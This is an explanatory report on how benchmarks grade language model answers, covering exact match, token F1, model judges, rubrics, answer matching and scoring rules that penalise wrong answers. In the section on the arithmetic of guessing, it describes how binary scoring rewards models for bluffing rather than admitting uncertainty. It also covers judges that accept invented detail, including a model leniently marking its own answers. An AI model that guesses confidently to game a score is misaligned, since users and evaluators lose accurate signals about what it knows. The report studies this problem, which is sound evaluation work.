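# Marking language models' answers: exact match for short answers, GPT-4 and later models as judges for long ones

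## How benchmarks mark short and long answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers put to language models in order to compare them. Each question usually comes with a reference answer, the answer that the benchmark's authors hold to be correct. The model under test writes a response, a grader marks it, and the benchmark's score is normally the average of the marks. A grader can be any procedure that turns a response into a mark: a few lines of code, a human expert or a second language model. (Papers on training, where the same procedures supply the reward, often use the word "verifier".)

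Benchmarks mark most answers by exact match or with a judge. Exact match accepts a response only if its text is identical to a reference answer after simple clean-up, such as converting capitals to lower case and removing stray punctuation. It is the simplest of the rule-based graders, which consist of hand-written code. A judge is a language model that receives the response, marking instructions and often the reference answer, and returns a verdict. Benchmarks tend to use exact match when the answer is a letter, a number or a name, and a judge when it is a sentence or longer.

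### From prompt to mark

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "How long does a train take to cover 42 kilometres at 70 kilometres an hour?", with the reference answer "36 minutes". The prompt contains the question and an instruction to finish with a line starting with "Answer". The model does the division and ends with "Answer: 36 Minutes." A short program finds that line, removes the label and the full stop, converts capitals to lower case and compares the result with the reference. The two strings are identical, so the response scores 1.

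Another model does the same sum and ends with "Answer: 0.6 hours". This is also correct, but the program gives it 0 because the strings differ. Marking a correct answer wrong is called a false negative, and marking a wrong answer correct is called a false positive.

The question "Why do bridges have expansion joints?" needs a longer answer. The reference answer states that steel and concrete lengthen in heat and shorten in cold, and that the joints leave room for this movement so that the deck does not crack. A model responds that a bridge grows on a hot day and shrinks on a cold night, that gaps between the sections take up the difference, and that without them the structure would damage itself. The two answers share almost no phrases, so exact match would reject the response. A judge receives the question, the reference and the response, is instructed to decide whether the two answers agree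 in meaning, and returns "yes". If the judge also accepted another model's fluent response that the gaps exist to drain rainwater, that would be a false positive.

An answer to the bridge question could also earn part marks under a rubric, a list of points that the grader marks one by one. The rubric might have three points: the materials change length with temperature, the joints leave room for the change, and this prevents damage. An answer that covers two of them scores 2/3.

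The two examples use the reference answer differently. Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "golden answer" for either the exact text that a response must match or an example of a good answer that a human or machine grader compares with the response. According to the guide, a team usually writes its questions and reference answers once but pays for grading every time it runs the test.

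Benchmarks still use string comparison in large part because it is fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists these advantages, but also says that string checks are brittle when a valid response departs from the expected pattern. Model graders can handle free-form text and catch nuance, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same response, and need calibration against human graders. The best automatic tools for telling whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same class of system that the benchmark is supposed to test, and no choice of grader removes this problem. A benchmark that moves from exact match to a model judge avoids many false negatives but becomes subject to the judge's reading errors.

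Evaluators could avoid the problem by writing only questions with short, fixed answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, cautions against drifting into this. Deciding to automate marking creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability the evaluator cares about.

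### Accuracy and preference

Researchers also use judges for a different task, deciding which of two answers is better. The two tasks are easy to confuse because the same models do both with similar prompts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and described three forms of it. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the same three formats, and recommends giving the judge a reference for factual tasks where its own knowledge may be unreliable.

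A preference is relative, so one of two answers about the bridge can win even if both are wrong. A correct but curt answer can also lose to a friendlier one. Pairwise comparison scales badly too, since *n* models form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 pairs for 12 models. It is useful where no reference answer exists, as with a request for a travel blog post, and this was the case that interested Zheng and colleagues. Their best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Because those votes were preferences, the result does not show that GPT-4 could tell right answers from wrong ones at that rate.

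A small test in the same paper suggests that it could not, at least without help. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. In some cases GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was judging. Ten questions are very few, and GPT-4 is an old model, but it makes sense that a reference would help, because comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than solving the problem. From here on, this report discusses accuracy against a reference.

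### The pairing in 2023

*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tests models on long documents, with 20 tasks, 508 documents and more than 2,000 questions. It marks closed-ended tasks (multiple choice, true or false, school mathematics and predicting a program's output) by exact match. For open-ended tasks (summaries and questions that call for written answers), it uses GPT-4 as a judge, but only on 96 questions. Grading that subset cost about $5, whereas grading four full datasets would have cost about $100.

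GPT-4 could not take in whole documents of this length, so it had to rely on the question and the reference answer. An and colleagues therefore added an instruction that details absent from the reference must not count in a response's favour. What GPT-4 returned, however, was a preference. It compared each response with one from GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, an older OpenAI model, in both orders, which makes 192 comparisons per model. The published figures correspond to

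win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

Anthropic's Claude 1.3, with 96 wins and 42 ties, scores 60.9%, which does not measure how many of its answers were correct. GPT-4-32k led Claude 1.3 by 73.1 to 66.0 on the closed group, but Claude 1.3 was ahead on the open group. An and colleagues attribute this to Claude's capacity for longer inputs. They may well be right, but the two groups have different graders as well as different questions.

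The same paper makes a good case against counting the words that a response shares with the reference, an older compromise between exact match and model judges. On one set of questions from Google searches, Claude's word-overlap score (F1) rose from 9.8 to 57.8 when the prompt also stated how many words the answer should have. Its win rate as judged by GPT-4 changed much less, from 56.2% to 51.0%. Three human annotators also scored seven models on 85 open-ended questions. With the length instruction, GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, and the overlap measure ROUGE-L came fairly close (a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the instruction, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.5. This comparison covers the ranking of seven models and doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right about a single answer.

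*Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to marking for accuracy. Its benchmark, LooGLE, has 776 documents and 6,448 questions. One task removes the names of people, places and organisations from a summary of a film or television script, and the model has to fill them in. LooGLE marks these answers by exact match and by a looser partial match. GPT-4-32k scored 70.5 under exact match and 80.8 under partial match.

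For written answers to questions, GPT-4 received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to output only "True" or "False" according to whether the two answers meant the same. It scored summaries from 0 to 100 on completeness, consistency, fluency and grammar, so a summary could gain marks for good writing whether or not it was correct.

LooGLE's results also show that which model ranks higher can depend on the grading method. On the short questions, the version of GPT-4 with the smaller input window beat GPT-4-32k by 67.6 to 61.8 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. The judge's scores put GPT-4-32k ahead, by 71.5 to 54.0. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4-32k's lower overlap scores to its longer responses.

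"GPT-4 as a judge" now refers to a practice more than to a particular grader. The phrase stuck because GPT-4 was the strongest model available when researchers worked out the method, and many benchmarks' instructions specified it. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4 from its API, and newer benchmarks use newer models for the same task. The prompt is much the same, with a question, a reference, a response and an instruction to compare, but the error rates from 2023 do not necessarily apply to these models.

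### A design from 2026

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, November 2026) is a benchmark of 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. It has four types of question and marks each type by a different method.

| Type of question | Number | Grader | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 193 | Pattern search for the chosen option; a judge if the format is faulty | Right or wrong |
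| Short answer | 87 | Judge that tests for equivalence | Right or wrong |
| Form | 18 | Judge that checks each blank | Matching blanks / all blanks |
| Essay | 23 | Judge with key points from the model answer | Covered points / all points |

For multiple choice, the prompt tells the model to end with a line that gives the number of its choice, and a program searches for that pattern. The design differs most from 2023 in its marking of short answers, which now relies on a judge instead of string matching. The judge's instructions tell it to treat "18 months" and "1 year and 6 months" as the same answer, and to ignore differences between Japanese and Arabic numerals. This judge would have accepted "0.6 hours" for the train. However, it gives no credit for working, and it fails any response with no identifiable final answer. If a question has several blanks, one mismatch makes the whole answer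 wrong.

Some forms have about 40 blanks, many of which depend on one another, so all-or-nothing marking would lose most of the information. The judge compares the form with the answer key entry by entry and reports two whole numbers, the number of matching entries and the total number of entries.

To mark an essay, the judge breaks the reference answer into key points. Each is a conclusion, a rule or requirement that supports it, or an application of the rule to the facts. The judge then decides whether the response covers each point in substance. A false statement loses no marks unless it contradicts a key point, so a long essay can contain invented law and still get full marks. The judge also makes a new list of key points each time, so two markings of the same essay may divide by different numbers of points.

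GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is older than every model it marked, did all of this marking. Because both the responses and the verdicts can vary between runs, Sugiura and colleagues ran every model three times and averaged the results. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade one run of each model with the same prompts, on the 128 questions that are not multiple choice. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.94, no model's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed the same.

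That supports the ranking more strongly than the individual marks. Depending on the model, the two judges gave identical marks on only 71% to 84% of the questions, and for GPT-6 Astra, one of the two strongest models, the correlation was 0.72. The overall score also obscures some of the disagreement because one of the six exams, worth a sixth of the total, is entirely multiple choice.

The tax accountant exam is the hardest to mark. It contains all 23 essays and 17 of the 18 forms, and its answer key comes from a private preparatory school, not from the examiners. The two leading models score at least 96% on every other exam, but the best score on this one is 79.4%. The questions are presumably harder, and the models do lack some knowledge of the law, but part of the shortfall could come from the key or the marking. A second judge using the same key and prompts would not reveal this. For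 that reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample of responses.

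## Scoring short answers by exact match

With exact match, most of the work is in writing the questions. The program only compares strings, so it marks a correct answer wrong if nobody listed it. The writers therefore need questions with only one answer, and they have to get that answer right.

### Questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, uses a judge to mark responses, but its rules for questions are the ones that exact match needs. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked for questions with a single indisputable answer. A writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, but could ask which city the couple met in. The answer also had to stay the same over time, have a web page to support it, and be available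 by the end of 2023. To keep the questions hard, each writer looked at four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. They had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and the judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. They read all 56 and found that 15 were correct answers the judge had rejected, and 13 were the third person's own mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. The other 28 revealed real faults in the questions. In one case, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. This method can't detect an error that all three people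 took from the same source, so the true share may be higher.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later checked the set more strictly and kept only 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They made most of the cuts to reduce repetition and improve balance (119 of the original questions concerned the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) or to exclude websites whose owners restrict AI crawlers. Of the 1,218 questions left after those steps, they dropped 101 for ambiguity or conflicting sources and another 44 because the sources for a number differed by more than 5%. Those two groups make up 12% of the 1,218, four times the original estimate.

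The two figures conflict less than they seem to. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and a question with a faulty reference answer is likely to be among those. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty risks favouring questions with faulty reference answers.

They also set accepted ranges for numerical answers. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct. Counts up to 50 must still be exact. Medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and those above 10,000 about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. Later benchmarks follow similar rules for questions. In the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that tests memory for facts, each question must either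 ask about something that never changes or include the date it refers to, and Wikipedia must contain the answer.

### From response to mark

As in the train example, a program first isolates the final answer, which works only if the model follows the format set by the prompt. The program then normalises the response and every reference answer in the same way. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps, which go back to a 2016 reading test. The program converts capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation, and drops the articles "a", "an" and "the". This crude clean-up turns "P-A-D-A-W-A-N." into "padawan", which matches the reference "Padawan", but it also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not match "s block".

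An exact match with any one of the reference answers now scores 1, and anything else scores 0. Token F1 gives part marks instead. It treats both answers as unordered collections of words and counts the words that they share:

precision = shared words / words in the response

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With several reference answers, the response gets the highest of its F1 scores.

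Suppose the question is when the United States flag gained its 50th star, and the only reference answer is "July 4, 1960".

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4, 1960. | Yes | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| The United States flag gained its 50th star on July 4, 1960. | Yes | 0 | 3/11 | 3/3 | 0.43 |
| 1960 | Yes, but less precise | 0 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
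| July 4, 1959 | No | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The full sentence is correct but wordy. Its exact-match score is 0, and its F1 is 0.43 because eight of its eleven remaining words are not in the reference. The wrong date has a higher F1 than either of the correct answers that exact match rejects. Adding "1960" to the list of references would make exact match accept the third response but not the second.

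### What exact match missed in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues compared exact match with human marking. They drew 301 random questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of these searched Wikipedia and produced a short answer from what they found. The other two both used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, one with no examples in the prompt and the other with 64 example questions and answers. Two of the authors marked all 1,490 distinct answers with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written an answer or whether it was a reference answer. A third annotator settled the 202 answers they disagreed on.

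The table shows the percentage of answers each grader accepted for five of the 12 systems. BEM is a small model that other researchers had trained to recognise equivalent answers.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
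| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Without examples, InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human marking. Adding 64 examples nearly tripled its exact-match score but raised its human-marked score by only 4.4 points, so most of the apparent gain came from format. All 12 systems scored lower by exact match than by human marking, by 24 points on average. The gap ranged from 12.9 points for DPR to 58.8 for InstructGPT without examples, so the two methods also ranked the systems differently. EMDR² ranked first by exact match, but human marking put it below InstructGPT with examples, which was second to last by exact match. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.23 between exact match and human marking, and 0.37 between token F1 and human marking.

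People accepted 493 answers that exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) reworded a reference answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or gave the right year inside a full sentence. Another 20.6% were responses to questions with more valid answers than the benchmark listed, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. In 15.0% of cases, the response was either more specific or less specific than the reference, as with "Orlando, Florida" in place of a stadium's name. In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

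BEM, InstructGPT and GPT-4 each recovered most of the 493 answers but still rejected 217, 149 and 137 of them respectively. All three were weakest on long answers with invented detail. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of those contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT, in effect marking its own work, accepted 30 of the 47. BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9, or about 6% and 3% of all 301 questions. InstructGPT's leniency helps explain why it scored the version without examples 9 points above the version with them, while people ranked the two the other way round. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human marking, but newer judges have since put that in doubt for short answers.

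### Repairs and their costs

A longer list of reference answers can keep exact match from rejecting correct answers that are worded differently. Benchmark developers can collect aliases from a knowledge base, a structured store of facts about people, places and things, but numbers and ordinary phrases rarely have entries there.

A marker can also write each reference answer as a regular expression, a pattern that matches a set of strings. For the flag question, `(July 4,? )?1960` matches the year alone and the full date with or without a comma. Someone has to write a pattern for every question and anticipate the variants. Kamalloo and colleagues tested the method on 444 questions from a 2002 competition. It ranked seven modern systems in the same order as human marking did, except that the two versions of InstructGPT swapped places. Scores were still too low, by 9.9 points on average. A hand-engineered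 system from 2002 scored 88.1% with the patterns, higher than any of the modern systems, and InstructGPT overtook it only when people did the marking.

A looser test is to accept any response that contains a reference answer as a substring. This test accepts the full sentence about the flag, but it also produces false positives. One of Wei and colleagues' examples asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal in a World Cup match, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is wrong but contains the right name. A model could pass the test by listing every plausible player.

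Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this trade-off on 141 answers from two models, using human marks as the standard. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The substring test rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. The prompt told both models to give only a concise answer. Exact match did much worse on the paper's second set, which consists largely of answers from 2023 chat systems. For 384 of these answers, the table shows the average share of a mark that correct answers lost and wrong answers gained.

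| Grader | Lost by correct answers | Gained by wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Substring test | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Judge with references, right or wrong | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader. The other judge in the table is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, given the list of reference answers.

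Exact match rejects many correct answers, but the answers it accepts are almost always correct, so it is sensible to run it first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. On the 141 answers, exact match would settle 67 with very little compute and leave 74 for the judge, 48 of them correct. The judge's errors could then affect only those 74. The first step needs to compare the whole answer, because a substring test would accept the van Dijk and Weghorst answers before they reached the judge.

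A judge given only the reference answers cannot make up for what they leave out. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that an existing dataset labelled incorrect but their annotators found to be correct after looking up the facts. Judges with only the references gave these answers 0.29 to 0.34 of a mark on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a sample from that dataset, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong.

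FactForm therefore accepts an answer that matches a reference, and checks any other answer against a short note that a language model writes from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the response cannot bias the evidence in its favour. The judge fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts its choices into a score. FactForm's two error rates in the table average 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best alternative, but it costs about four times as much per answer ($0.0034 against $0.0008). Most of its advantage comes from answers that the references miss. The plain judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset had marked correct. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's lead in average error rate disappeared. If a benchmark's references are complete and up to date, the extra step is probably not worth paying for.

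The one-sided errors of exact match also distort decisions that rely on its marks. Feng and colleagues compared ways of adjusting the confidence a model states in its answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the mark (1 or 0), where lower is better. By exact match, the adjusted confidences scored 0.239 better than the raw ones on the 141 answers. By human marks they scored 0.103 worse, because the adjustment was based on exact-match marks and lowered the confidence in correct answers. When answers were accepted only at a confidence of 0.8 or more, the adjusted version accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the adjusted confidences were again worse by human marks, but the gap was only 0.017 and could be due to chance.

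### Multiple choice and answer matching

Multiple choice avoids these repairs because the answer is a single letter, but a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question. These results show that right and wrong options differ in recognisable ways, though a model that sees the question may not rely on those differences.

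Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The model answers the question freely, without seeing the options, and a second model decides whether the response matches the reference answer. They compared this with multiple choice and with a judge that decides whether the response is correct without a reference answer. They measured agreement by Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree.

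The results below are for one model's responses on MATH, a set of competition problems where a program can check whether two expressions are equal.

| Method | Agreement with the program's marks (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Each option shown alone, to accept or reject | 0.43 |
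| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model that was given the reference answer agreed more closely with the correct marks than a model nearly 400 times its size that graded without it. About 85% of the errors in multiple-choice scoring were false positives.

For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues had people mark responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only the questions that both markers considered specific enough to have one answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that used answer matching, which compares a response with a reference answer, agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers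 marked as correct. Removing the options changed some models' ranks and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by over 20%, so models could still improve on a benchmark that had looked nearly solved. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options.

The human markers in this study also compared responses with the reference, as few people could judge such questions otherwise. The figures therefore show that a model can do the comparison as well as a person can, but not that the references were right, since a person and a model using the same wrong reference can still agree. Feng and colleagues measured this gap by having people look up the facts. Requiring a unique answer also removed more than half of the questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get vague or multiple answers marked correct, and they suggest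 publishing multiple-choice scores alongside as a check.

### The arithmetic of guessing

All the methods so far mark each answer right or wrong, so to maximize its score a model should never admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

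Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it leaves those 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 64, but it also makes 36 false statements on average. If each wrong answer loses a point, leaving the 40 blank still scores 60, but guessing scores 60 + 4 − 36 = 28 on average.

With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess that has probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the penalty should therefore be *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (Kalai and colleagues print 2 by mistake) and 9 points for 90%. They propose stating the threshold in each benchmark question so that the penalty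 isn't hidden.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing false statements. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that bluff. Guessing does raise the expected score when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, but not all developers have followed that incentive. On SimpleQA in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unanswered, while OpenAI's GPT-4o left 1%.

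SimpleQA has a separate grade, "not attempted", for responses that neither give the reference answer nor contradict it. The grade is useful only if the final score takes account of it. Wei and colleagues combine two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, into an F-score by the same formula as token F1. With *c* correct answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, this works out as

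F-score = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

One more guess raises the F-score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 38% gains from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right, so the F-score still encourages a good deal of guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the alternative, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

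The choice of score can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, for an F-score of 35.0. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts Claude ahead, at −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

A grader also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's judge ten times on the same responses and found that many of those with the most varied verdicts were hedged or evasive. Their revised instructions count a response that lists several candidate answers as not attempted, unless it eventually commits to one of them. A model therefore can't get credit just for including the right answer in a list.

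AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, builds the penalty into its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the prompt tells models that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, have a judge sort the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). Two of their measures are

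index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

guessing rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The benchmark's second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (0.81 × 61%), which puts its index near −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

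Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-6 Astra with the highest index, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

Models with the same accuracy can guess at different rates. In the launch results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's guessing rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a lower guessing rate of 26%.

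A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The three lowest rates in the September 2026 list were 1%, 12% and 13%, and the 1% belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could score that low by declining to answer almost everything it did not know. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy. The index combines the two, deducting a fixed one point for each wrong answer.

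### The same fact in a longer answer

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives correct short answers also gets its facts right in long ones. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this by asking for the same facts both ways. They chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article they prepared five short questions and one long question covering all five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time and the 600 long ones separately. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared every fact with its reference answer.

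Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. For nearly every model, a fact received the same mark in the short and long answers in 73% to 78% of cases, and every model got more facts wrong in both than right in both. When the marks differed, the short answer was usually the correct one. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the question asked for to 30.1% for the fifth.

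Errors also came in runs. The next fact was correct 24% of the time after three wrong facts in a row, compared with 57% after four correct ones. Ul Islam and colleagues see this as momentum within a response. Some of the pattern presumably reflects the choice of articles, since a model that knows a popular topic well will tend to get all five facts right.

Marking errors may also explain part of the mismatch between short and long answers. The judge disagreed with a human annotator on 8.0% of the short answers and 5.2% of the long ones. If those errors were independent, about 12% of the facts on which the model was consistent would still get different marks, and the measured mismatch was only 22% to 27%. Random errors would not explain why accuracy falls from the first fact to the fifth. The models were all small, and the leading models of 2026 may do better. Still, a score on short questions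 is weak evidence about the facts in a model's long answers, so those facts need to be marked separately.

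## Grading long answers with a judge

To mark long answers, a benchmark's developers write a prompt template and a small program. The template contains the marking instructions and slots for the question, the response and, in most cases, a reference answer or a source text. For each response, the program fills the slots, sends the prompt to the judge, finds the verdict in the reply and converts it into a number.

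### Two prompts and their outputs

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge with a simple prompt. The prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and tells the judge to use the reference to decide whether the response is correct. The judge must write only "correct" or "incorrect" on the first line and a brief explanation on the next. The grading program needs to read only the first line, but it must match the whole word because "incorrect" contains "correct".

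Loong, a benchmark of 1,600 questions about collections of financial reports, court judgments and research papers, has GPT-4 grade answers on a scale from 1 to 100 instead. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prints the judge prompt, which asks for accuracy and completeness. An accurate response agrees in meaning with the reference answer, gives the right numbers in the right order and invents nothing. A complete one contains all the key points but need not elaborate on them. GPT-4 first explains its assessment in at most 100 words, then gives the score inside double square brackets so that a program can easily find it. It grades against the reference answer without receiving the documents, which can run to 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question.

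Other prompts ask for a fixed last line, such as "Final Judgment: Yes" in the mathematics prompt of *VerifyBench* (2025), or for JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Judges don't always follow the format. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked for a single JSON object and often had to extract it from surrounding text, but recovered every verdict. Developers need a rule for output that the program can't read. Running the judge again is better than recording a zero, which would penalise the tested model for the judge's mistake.

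### Binary marks, scales and rubrics

A binary mark is easy to interpret because a model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge accepted. A person can also check any verdict by marking the answer themselves. But an answer that misses one point out of ten gets the same zero as one that is entirely wrong.

A scale keeps that difference, but a score of 70 means little unless the prompt defines it. Loong's prompt defines only 100, for an answer that fully meets both criteria. Wang and colleagues therefore publish the share of answers that scored 100 alongside the average score, and the two measures can rank models differently. On the tasks that involve sorting information into groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher average than GPT-4o (45.8 against 44.3) but fewer perfect answers (7% against 9%). GPT-4o's perfect answers account for only 9 of its 44.3 points, and the rest came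 from partial scores that GPT-4 assigned without definitions in the prompt.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, used a shorter scale, from 0 to 5, and described every level. For ambiguous factual questions, a 5 requires every fact to be accurate and relevant, a 4 allows a minor error, and a 2 means that about half the facts are right. In the prompt, they also included marked examples and told GPT-4 that the reference is not the only correct answer. GPT-4 marked each answer three times because its scores varied.

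They compared these scores with the average of three people's marks on 75 answers from each of two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.76 on the ambiguous questions and 0.72 on ELI5, a set of questions that call for simple explanations. Automatic measures correlated much less with people's marks. Searching the answer for the reference's short answers gave a correlation of 0.48 on the ambiguous questions, and checking which of the reference's claims appeared in the answer gave 0.43 on ELI5.

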